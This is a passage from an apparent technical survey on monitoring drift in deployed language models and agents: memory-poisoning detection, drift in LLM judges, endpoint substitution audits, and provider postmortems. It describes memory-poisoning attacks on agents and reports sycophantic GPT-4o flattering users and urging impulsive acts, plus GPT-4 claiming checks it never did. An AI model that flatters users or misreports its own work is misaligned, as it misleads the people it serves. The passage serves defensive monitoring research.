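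Replaying runs is too slow for live use, so Pan and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to predict the labels from what the agent knows before it acts. They tested it on three collections of memory attacks. The strongest baseline was Claude Opus 5, which received a few examples and the same information. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the results were:

| Test collection | Memories that cause drift | AUC, best baseline | AUC, DriftGuard | Detected at 10% false alarms |
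|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 67% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 0.85 | 0.94 | 73% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 0.73 | 0.83 | 55% |

Most of DriftGuard's alarms would still be false. Among 1,000 memories from MPBench, 41 cause drift. DriftGuard would flag 23 of these and 96 harmless ones. A false alarm does little harm because the system rewrites a flagged memory instead of deleting it. In one test of live defense, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 47% to 5%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 48% to 77%. The defense added about 1.5 seconds per task.

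Pan and colleagues note that changing one memory at a time misses effects that several memories produce together. Dabas and colleagues gave agents five or six memories with the same bias, and found that even a small fraction of biased memories could produce nearly the full effect. This suggests that rewriting one of six such memories would change little, so DriftGuard could label every one of them harmless.

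### When an LLM scores the traces

When no software test can check an agent's work, a firm can use another LLM as a judge to score each conversation for helpfulness or accuracy. CUSUM or ADWIN can then monitor the scores for changes. But if the average score falls, either the agent got worse or the judge became stricter.

LLM judges can change without their users intending it. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed models, had a Gemini judge score the same 150 answers on two consecutive days. On the first day, the judge labeled 75 answers as endorsing a biased claim. The next day, it gave 24 of those a different label. The command-line program used to reach the model had updated itself and begun adding about 520 tokens before each prompt, which probably caused the change.

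*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment with the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. A measure of how strongly a judge's preferences influenced an agent fell from 1.18 to exactly zero in all eight runs. The researchers consider a silent model update the only plausible explanation. A fault in the test software could also produce an exact zero in every run, although the researchers checked that the protocol and endpoint were the same.

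Announced upgrades also change scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same proposals for machine learning research:

| Judge upgrade | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Change in the top 30% of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, within chance | 39% |
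| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Some of the turnover in the top 30% is probably variation between runs. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which is a worse problem than leniency. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on its scores would raise an alarm at the upgrade, but afterward the scores would hardly change even if the agent deteriorated. The judge's written comments were still specific to each proposal, so reading a few of them would not have revealed the problem.

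Zhang and Yang recommend collecting about 200 scores on known items from a new judge before it replaces the old one. If all the scores have shifted by a similar amount, the firm can recalibrate them. If the ranking of the items has changed, the firm has to score the old items again. If the new judge gives most items the same score, the firm should not use it.

A judge behind an API can change after such a trial, so the check has to continue. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, keeps a fixed set of answers that people have scored, called anchors, and regularly has the current judge score one of them again. With the judge's score y and the human score h both between 0 and 1, the monitor follows

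g = (y − h + 1) / 2

If people scored an answer 0.6 and the judge scores it 0.7, g is 0.55. If the judge later scores it 0.5, g falls to 0.45. The answers and human scores never change, so a lasting shift in g can only come from the judge. One betting test, like those described earlier, checks g for such a shift, and another monitors the live scores. If the test on g raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the live alarm, the system attributes the change to the judge.

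Li tested this on streams of 1,200 items from two existing datasets with human ratings, and switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash at item 300. The change in average scores was small, at most 0.07. On the first dataset, detection depended heavily on the number of anchors:

| Anchors | One rescored every | Switch detected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 items | 4 of 60 runs |
| 150 | 8 items | 37 of 60 runs |
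| 200 | 5 items | 60 of 60 runs |

Even the largest setup took a median of about 500 items to detect the switch, and it did so in only 50 of 60 runs on the second dataset. Li also gave the original judge a stricter prompt, which lowered its scores enough to trigger false alarms about the agent. When the system waited up to 300 items for an anchor alarm, it correctly attributed 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and all 120 on the second.

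Common classical methods did worse on the same anchor scores. A z-test on a rolling window, repeated after every observation at the 5% level, raised false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing changed. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, had a false-alarm rate of 8% after calibration but detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of runs on the first dataset.

Anchors don't reveal when an unchanged judge is given new kinds of cases that it handles badly. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a fixed judge can agree less with people after users' behavior or a firm's policies change. If the shop starts to sell plane tickets, anchors about damaged parcels won't show whether the judge can assess answers about cancelled flights. The firm therefore also needs people to score a fresh sample of live conversations.

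*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly check on an LLM judge in a commercial recommendation service. Every week, at least three people label about 300 explanations, with extra weight on new items in the catalog. The team compares the judge's agreement with the majority label to each person's agreement with it, so a week of difficult cases doesn't count against the judge if people also disagree more. The judge's agreement stayed within the human range in every week of a large trial. Reviewers still repeatedly found kinds of failure that the agreement scores did not show, and when a pattern recurred, the team revised its guidelines and retuned the judge.

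## Observation of commercial services over time

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers introduced the change themselves or chose the day it happened. A customer of a commercial service can see only the service's answers and whatever the provider announces. Since 2023, several teams have monitored such services from outside. They found many signs of unannounced changes but could rarely confirm what had happened.

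### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. One task was to decide whether a number is prime. In the first version of the paper, accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

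Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. On that test, a model that always answers "yes" scores 100% and one that always answers "no" scores zero. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that the model's default answer had flipped. This is a change in behavior (what a model does with a given prompt), but it doesn't show a loss of capability (what a model can do with a suitable prompt).

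Chen and colleagues revised the test in October 2023 to use 500 primes and 500 composites. Accuracy now fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Their breakdown of the answers gives the accuracy on each kind of number:

| Numbers | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The June version called nearly every number composite, so it did about as well as chance. But the March version recognized 70% of the composites, which is better than Narayanan and Kapoor's test suggested, probably because the two tests used different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% have a factor below 30 and many are even.

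The prompt also told the model to think step by step. The March version's answers averaged 638 characters and the June version's averaged 4. Without the step-by-step instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the March version's lead came from steps that the June version no longer wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed that the steps had disappeared, but doubted that the model had ever carried out the checks it described. In one March answer, it listed the possible divisors and said that none of them divided the number, without trying any.

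Classical statistics would have detected this change without labels. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on answer length would have raised an alarm almost at once. On the balanced test, the share of "composite" answers rose from 36% to 99%, which gives a PSI of about 3. Neither result shows whether the model got better or worse. Accuracy would have been misleading if the probe prompts had covered only one kind of number. On composites alone, accuracy rose from 70% to nearly 100%, so DDM, which reacts only to rising error rates, would have raised no alarm.

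A similar problem affected the coding task. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the June version had started adding other text around the code, and the researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct. The drop is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, but an agent whose harness runs the output unedited would still have broken.

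OpenAI offered both versions under dated names, so the study isn't evidence of an undisclosed update. The company denied degrading GPT-4. It also wrote in July 2023 that performance might get worse on some tasks, as Scientific American reported.

### Endpoints that differ from published weights

When a model's weights are public, an auditor can run the model and compare its answers with those from a commercial endpoint. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues did this for 31 endpoints from nine companies, covering four of Meta's Llama models. They applied the Hamming test described earlier to characters instead of tokens.

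Because many users accept 16-bit weights, the researchers failed an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the model. Both p-values had to be below 0.01 in at least five of ten repeated samples. If the repeats were independent, an endpoint serving either version would fail by chance about once in 40 million audits.

Eleven endpoints failed:

| Provider | Endpoints that failed |
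|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 of 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 3 of 4 |
| Groq | 2 of 4 |
| Fireworks | 1 of 4 |
| Replicate | 1 of 2 |
| Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra, Together | 0 of 13 |

Such a strict rule makes false alarms very unlikely but misses more real differences. Together disclosed that it quantized its models, yet all its endpoints passed. Three of the eleven failures appeared with coding or chat prompts but not with the Wikipedia passages, and the researchers used the coding and chat prompts only on the two smaller models. The true number of differing endpoints could therefore be higher. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together. The researchers disclose this and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

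Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, which is a different company's model. The Perplexity version's answers also varied less than they should have. It named the same publisher and year in all three continuations that the paper prints for one book title. A sampling setting could cause this even if the weights were correct. Only Fireworks and Together had disclosed any optimization that alters outputs.

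The audit doesn't establish that any endpoint drifted, because an endpoint may have differed from the published weights from the start. Detecting a change requires sampling the same endpoint repeatedly.

### Tracking endpoints over months

Repeated sampling used to be too expensive to sustain. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that a project called DailyBench ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's one-token method was cheap enough to query 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025.

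Each hour, they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them, using the average absolute difference in log probabilities, S. They reported a change when S was above 1.0 and also at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This happened 37 times, on 29 endpoints:

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years observed | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
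| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 changes were probably duplicates, because they affected free versions of models whose paid versions also changed. OpenAI's endpoints had no detected changes, but with only 6.9 endpoint-years of data, a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year is still plausible.

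The decision rule must have missed many small changes. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, but in the laboratory the same method detected a single step of fine-tuning. The rule also misses brief changes. If a provider switches models for six hours, the new responses fill only a quarter of a 24-hour window, so the shift would have to be about four times as large as a lasting one to raise an alarm.

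Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. If all the endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Azure served closed models, endpoints serving open models also changed more often, at about 1.1 changes per endpoint-year compared with 0.3 for closed ones. Companies that serve open-weight models can change what customers receive even though the published weights stay fixed.

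The researchers asked some of the providers about the earlier changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None confirmed or denied a particular change.

In early 2026, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 inexpensive endpoints using border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next. Once a day for 23 days, they sent each endpoint up to five of these prompts, three times each, and measured how far the answers were from a reference sample. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition.

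The four-day requirement filters out most of the chance alarms that result from using so few answers per check. It also excludes changes near the start or end of the study and any replacement that the provider reversed within four days. Eight changes in 3.3 endpoint-years is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 5. This is nearly three times the 2025 rate, but it is not good evidence that changes became more common, because the estimate rests on only eight changes and the two studies used different endpoints and rules.

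One of the eight changes has a documented cause. On January 29, Together AI's changelog recorded that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would go to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model with about twice as many parameters. Two other changes involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had redirected requests for that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, so the other two companies may have made the same replacement.

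Together disclosed this update in its changelog, so customers who read the changelog could have learned of it without statistical monitoring. But an agent that kept sending requests to the old model name would have received answers from the new model, and its operator might never have read the changelog.

### Requests that go to another model

The changes in these studies lasted for days or longer and affected most requests to an endpoint. A provider can also send individual requests to another model, which looks different to a monitor:

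| Change | What regular probe prompts would show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement of a version | A lasting jump on many probes | Together's move from Mistral to Ministral |
| New serving software | A lasting shift, often small | A Chutes endpoint whose tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of its tokenizer |
| Routing of single requests | Nothing, unless a probe is among the requests sent elsewhere | Claude Fable 5 |

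When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed that an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists these topics as cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and building cutting-edge AI. It says that Fable 5 can also refuse such requests instead of handing them over, and that users see a message when the weaker model answers. Anthropic had tuned the safeguards conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and on average they would trigger in less than 5% of sessions.

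A particular firm's rate could be far from the 5% average. The shop's customer-service agent might never trigger a safeguard, while an agent that reviews code for security holes might trigger one in a large share of its sessions. Neither operator could find its own rate with probe prompts such as "x" or a passage from Wikipedia, because they are unlikely to trigger any safeguard.

The share of rerouted requests can also drift while both models stay the same. Anthropic said at the launch that it was working to reduce false positives. Suppose the safeguards send 40% of the code-review agent's requests to Opus 4.8 at first and 20% after an adjustment. The average quality of the agent's work could improve noticeably, though neither model was updated. If the harness records which model answered each request, the operator can calculate the PSI between the two periods. It is about 0.20, enough to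 justify an investigation under the usual thresholds. When rerouting is disclosed, counting the notices is therefore better than testing the agent's output text.

To save money, a provider could also secretly answer some requests, perhaps one in ten, with a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that no single response reveals such partial substitution. Statistics computed over a whole window also have trouble detecting it, because the answers that still come from the advertised model dilute the difference. With 200 answers in each window, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on perplexity described earlier would usually miss a 10% substitution.

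*API-TAIL* instead looks for individual responses that the claimed model would be unlikely to write at any temperature, so even a few responses from a substitute can stand out. The researchers collected 143,955 responses, including some from 26 endpoints they treated as honest and some from six substitute models. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each honest endpoint. When a substitute wrote 10% of the responses, the method detected it with a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. Other tests, calibrated to tolerate the same legitimate settings, had no power against a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

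Related methods try to estimate how much a provider has substituted one model for another. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests this on relays, which pass requests to other companies' models, by mixing models in known proportions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) checks that a changed setting doesn't register as a changed model. A slight change in temperature gave an estimated substitution of 0.04, while a different base model gave 0.53.

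False accusations of model substitution are hard to avoid because honest providers often change their settings. *AgentProv* (2026) found that a provider's own system prompt can make text-based tests report a substitution that never took place. For agents, it instead applies an MMD test to the tools a model chooses in fixed situations, and this test detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that a new system prompt or sampling setting may also change which tools a model chooses, so this test could lead to the same false accusations.

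This matters less to an operator looking for drift, who wants an alarm when the agent starts choosing different tools, whether or not the provider has kept its promises.

### PSI and Kolmogorov–Smirnov on repeated answers

The studies above used statistics designed for language models. *The Dice Roll Method*, in its corrected version from September 2026, applies PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test directly to answers from commercial services. The protocol sends the same prompt many times and records which brands the model recommends. To check for drift, it splits the answers to each prompt into an earlier and a later half. The paper's author is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which sells a product based on the protocol.

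The drift check used 150 answers from three models, each of which answered each of five questions about Valentine's gifts ten times. All the answers came from a single 36-minute run, so real drift was unlikely. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the number of brands per answer raised no alarm for any of the 15 combinations of model and question, but the median population stability index (PSI) was 0.63, far above the usual "rebuild the model" threshold of 0.25.

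Both results follow from the tiny samples. With five answers in each half and no change in behavior, the average PSI is approximately 0.4 × (B − 1), where B is the number of bins. That is 0.4 with two bins and 0.8 with three. The approximation is rough for such small counts, but a PSI of 0.63 is clearly not unusual.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could not have raised an alarm. Even if all five later answers had named more brands than any of the five earlier ones, the exact p-value would have been 2/252, or about 0.008, and the Bonferroni correction for 15 tests required a p-value below 0.0033. The absence of alarms is therefore no evidence that the answers were stable.

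The brand counts were also unreliable. For two of the three models, most of the "brands" were word fragments, such as "ember" inside longer words. The drift test in the paper's first version used a field that counted the word "research", and some of that version's other results came from synthetic data. The corrected version withdraws those results. A drift statistic doesn't reveal such errors because it only compares the numbers it is given, so someone has to check the extracted feature against a sample of the original answers.

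Data from other research groups made a better test. One group gave ChatGPT a political questionnaire 100 times under five personas, and also asked it politically neutral questions as a control. With the answers split into halves of 50, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged none of the 180 control combinations and PSI flagged one. A third test, based on regression, flagged 142, which revealed a fault in the test. On the political questions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged 16% of combinations, mostly with no persona or a moderate one. ChatGPT may well have changed while the data were being collected, but no record of an update confirms it.

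Since this check, the protocol has required at least 20 runs in each half for PSI. This is still too few for the customary thresholds, because PSI with four bins would average about 0.3 even when nothing has changed. The protocol also now requires a flagged shift to exceed a margin of practical importance. In a third dataset, which measured accuracy on benchmark tasks, the flagged combinations differed between halves by only 0.7 percentage points on average.

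### What observation cannot show without ground truth

Researchers in a laboratory can count how many of the changes they introduced a detector finds, but an outside observer doesn't know how many changes a provider made. The 37 changes from 2025 could therefore be most of the large ones or a small fraction. Small, brief and gradual changes are most likely to be missing.

The number of false alarms is also uncertain. If S followed a normal distribution, a value 12 standard deviations above the average would almost never occur by chance. But server noise may not be normally distributed, and for an arbitrary distribution the only guarantee is that fewer than 0.7% of values lie that far above the average. That could still be about 2,600 of the roughly 375,000 hours of observation. The additional requirement that S exceed 1.0 probably removed most such cases, and many of the time series in the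 paper show a clear, lasting step. Both points suggest that false alarms were rare, but their rate was not measured.

*API-TAIL* assumes that its "honest" endpoints always served the advertised model, because the researchers could not inspect the providers' servers. If a provider had secretly used another model for some answers, the researchers would have counted correct alarms as false ones or set the alarm threshold too high.

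An operator can get some ground truth for testing a monitor from announced model replacements, such as Together's. If the monitor detects ten out of ten, its true detection rate for such replacements is probably above 74%. This is little evidence of how well it detects subtler changes, which providers seldom announce. To estimate the false alarm rate, the operator can run the same monitor for months on a model that it hosts itself and leaves unchanged. A commercial endpoint will usually have more noise, so the estimate is a lower bound on the false alarm rate there.

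Data collected from outside a service rarely identifies the cause of a change. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared endpoints that served the same named model at different numerical precision. The visible text distinguished the endpoints with an AUC of 1.00 for one model, 0.85 for another and 0.67 for a third. But each precision came from a different provider, so other parts of the providers' software could equally explain the differences. Observing several providers that serve the same open model can narrow the possibilities. A change at only one provider probably comes from its own systems, while a change at several within days suggests a common cause, such as the retirement of an old version.

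Observers also have to assume that their probes receive the same service as ordinary traffic. A provider could recognize the probes and treat them differently, but service can also differ for more mundane reasons. For example, OpenAI's minimum of 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 applied to requests sent through the gateway OpenRouter but not to requests sent directly to OpenAI. A monitor that uses a gateway may therefore observe conditions that direct customers never experience, and vice versa. A short probe without tools or a system prompt may also reach different machines than a long agent session, and it won't trigger the same safeguards.

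The shop's operator can reduce this gap by sending probes through its own account, with the agent's usual settings and tools, at varying times of day. Some probes should be copies of past customer requests, with personal details removed. The operator should also record the model name, any version label and any provider notices that come with each live answer, because a provider that discloses routing or a redirect may do so only in those details.

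## Providers' reports on changes their checks missed

Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published several accounts of changes that made a product worse even though the company's checks had found nothing alarming. Unlike outside observers, providers can inspect their own servers and code, so they can explain the causes in detail. But the accounts include almost no data for a drift test, so in most cases readers can only infer from the cause which statistic would have moved.

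### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

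The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as math, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users received the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had reacted well. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy.

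A CUSUM chart set to detect a fall in thumbs-up ratings would probably not have raised an alarm, since training had just rewarded the model for earning them. The A/B test had the same weakness, because it relied partly on the same ratings. A general test on probe answers, such as the Hamming-kernel test, would almost certainly have raised an alarm. But it would probably have done so for each of OpenAI's five major GPT-4o updates in about a year, so the alarm would not have helped to identify sycophancy.

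A test of the specific behavior would have needed little data. Suppose the old version endorses a reckless plan in 10% of probe conversations and the new one in 25%. About 97 answers from each version are enough to detect this difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level. However, OpenAI had no score for this behavior. It was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its launch process.

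### Three serving faults at once

In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse while the weights stayed the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

| Fault | Period in 2025 | What went wrong | Statistic that could have moved (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | From August 5, with a first fix on September 4 | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers configured for inputs of up to a million tokens | Failure rate, split by type of server |
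| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2 | Servers occasionally gave a high probability to absurd tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Share of answers with characters from an unexpected script |
| Compiler bug | From late August to September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 | A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes dropped the best one | Share of repeated probes whose first token changes |

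Users noticed the problem first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a gradual release that starts with a small group. They missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read.

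The routing fault shows how a small share of bad requests can barely change an average. At first, it sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing made the fault worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

Anthropic doesn't report how often misrouted requests failed, so suppose that 5% of requests normally fail and that 30% of misrouted ones do. If a share s goes to the wrong servers, the overall failure rate is

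p₁ = 0.05 + 0.25 × s

The sample-size formula used earlier to compare two versions of a coding agent gives the number of requests each window needs to detect the rise from 5%, with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level:

| Traffic | Share misrouted | Overall failure rate | Requests per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 5.045% | 3.7 million |
| Sonnet 4 in early August | 0.8% | 5.2% | 190,000 |
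| Sonnet 4 in the worst hour | 16% | 9% | 630 |
| A user whose requests all go to the wrong servers | 100% | 30% | 32 |

The rise in the failure rate is proportional to the share s, so the number of requests needed is roughly proportional to 1/s². When the share rose twentyfold, that number fell by a factor of 300.

Anthropic handles far more than 190,000 requests, but a person or a program has to judge whether each one failed. A larger sample also doesn't correct for a change in the mix of requests. If hard requests fail 10% of the time and easy ones 4%, an increase of just over three percentage points in the share of hard requests produces the same rise in the failure rate, even when there is no fault.

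Splitting the data by user or server type works better than collecting more of it. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, and some had many. For a user whose requests all went to the wrong servers, 32 graded requests before and after would be enough to detect the change. Testing 10,000 users separately, with a Bonferroni correction, would raise this to about 120 requests each. It would have been better still to record the type of server behind each answer and compare failure rates between types within the same hour. That needs only a few dozen graded requests of each type, however rare misrouting is overall.

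A customer sending one probe an hour would have had little chance of detecting the change. Between August 5 and August 28, about 5 of 576 probes would have gone to a wrong server. If the customer tracked average log-probabilities over 24-hour windows, one response from a wrong server would have shifted the average by only a twenty-fourth of the difference between the servers.

Corrupted output, like the account deletions discussed earlier, is easiest to detect by counting it directly. Suppose stray foreign characters normally appear in one answer in 100,000, and the fault raised this to one in 1,000. An alarm set to go off when three or more answers in a window of 10,000 contain such characters would detect the fault 99.7% of the time and go off by chance in about 0.02% of windows. Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process after the incident, when it knew what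 to look for.

The compiler bug's history goes back to December 2024, when engineers found that one type of server occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0 and installed a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed to be the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. That bug's effects depended on the batch size, the operations that ran beforehand and even whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

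The two single-token methods described earlier may both have been poor at detecting this bug. It arose when the software selected a token, so log probabilities computed before that step might not have changed. Border inputs would also hide the bug, because their first token varies anyway. A dropped top token is easiest to detect with prompts where one token is clearly the most likely and should appear every time at temperature 0. If the bug affected one request in 200, sending such prompts 600 times would have a 95% chance of revealing it at least once.

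### Claude Code's harness

In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse, especially in the coding agent Claude Code. This time the causes were in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* names three changes:

| Change | In effect (2026) | What Anthropic's checks had shown | Statistic that could have moved (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
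| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly lower scores, much shorter waits | Reasoning tokens per step |
| Fault that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | No problem in code review, automated tests or use by staff | Share of input read from the cache, repeated tool calls |
| System prompt limiting text length | April 16 to April 20 | No regression in several weeks of testing | Words per answer |

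The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic knew that the lower default reduced quality somewhat and told users about it in a dialog when they opened the program. But it misjudged how many users would prefer to wait longer for better work. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible.

The second change was meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The harness was supposed to delete old reasoning once, at that point, but a bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn too. The agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive.

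The third change added an instruction to the system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on answer length would have raised an alarm almost at once, but the change was meant to shorten answers. It also made code quality worse. Anthropic discovered this during the investigation by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, detecting the drop with 80% power would take about 2,900 runs per prompt with independent samples. Running both prompts on the same tasks, as evaluations normally do, can reduce that number.

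Each change affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. At first, the company did not reproduce the problems in its own use of the product or in its evaluations.

Anthropic's API was unaffected, so an operator who sent "x" or a border input to the bare model every hour would have seen none of the changes in March and April. Probes sent through Claude Code would in principle have covered all three changes, but triggering the second required continuing a session that had been idle for more than an hour, which a fresh session could not do.

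Some people routinely work in such sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison had 11 of them open when the account came out, and estimates spending more time prompting in stale sessions than in new ones (Willison, 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). Anthropic's staff were also a poor reference sample. An internal experiment made the bug hard to reproduce, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the same build as the public.

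The best statistic for detecting this fault was probably the share of input tokens read from the cache. Providers cache input they have already processed and charge less for reusing it. Deleting a block of reasoning changes the input, so it no longer matches the cached copy. The share should therefore have dropped sharply after a long pause and stayed low. An operator that logs token usage can track this share without analyzing the text or grading answers. Users did notice that their usage limits ran out sooner than expected, which was a consequence of the cache misses.

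### What users found in their own logs

More than two weeks before Anthropic published its explanation, a detailed analysis of one user's Claude Code logs spread widely online. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) attributes it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, a LinkedIn post connected Laurenzo to the account that filed the complaint. The full text is also on developer Ben Vanik's page, where *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) says that Claude produced it from Vanik's own data. It is therefore not entirely clear whose logs they were.

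The analysis covers 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files from January 30 to April 1, 2026. It is a rare public case in which anyone can calculate a classical drift statistic for a deployed agent during a confirmed incident. The analysis itself gives the shares of reads and edits, from which the other columns follow:

| Period | Reads | Edits | Other calls | PSI against the first period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
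| January 30 to February 12 | 46.5% | 7.1% | 46.4% | |
| February 13 to March 7 | 37.7% | 13.2% | 49.1% | 0.058 |
| March 8 to March 23 | 31.0% | 15.4% | 53.6% | 0.137 |

A PSI of 0.137 is above the customary threshold for an investigation, and it is too large to be sampling noise. Other counts in the analysis imply about 16,000 tool calls in the first period and 97,000 in the third. If the calls were independent, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.0001 with samples of that size. Sessions averaged about 34 calls, so even if the calls within each session were perfectly correlated, that average would rise only to roughly 0.005.

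The pattern also fits the complaint. The agent's file reads per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, and the share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. According to Nolan, Laurenzo said Claude had moved from a "research-first" to an "edit-first" style.

The timing fits Anthropic's explanation much less well. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The bug that discarded reasoning began less than a week before the logs end, and the prompt that limited text length was introduced after they end. Of the three changes, only the lower effort could explain much of the data, and it could explain only the later part of the decline, from about three reads per edit in late February to about two in March.

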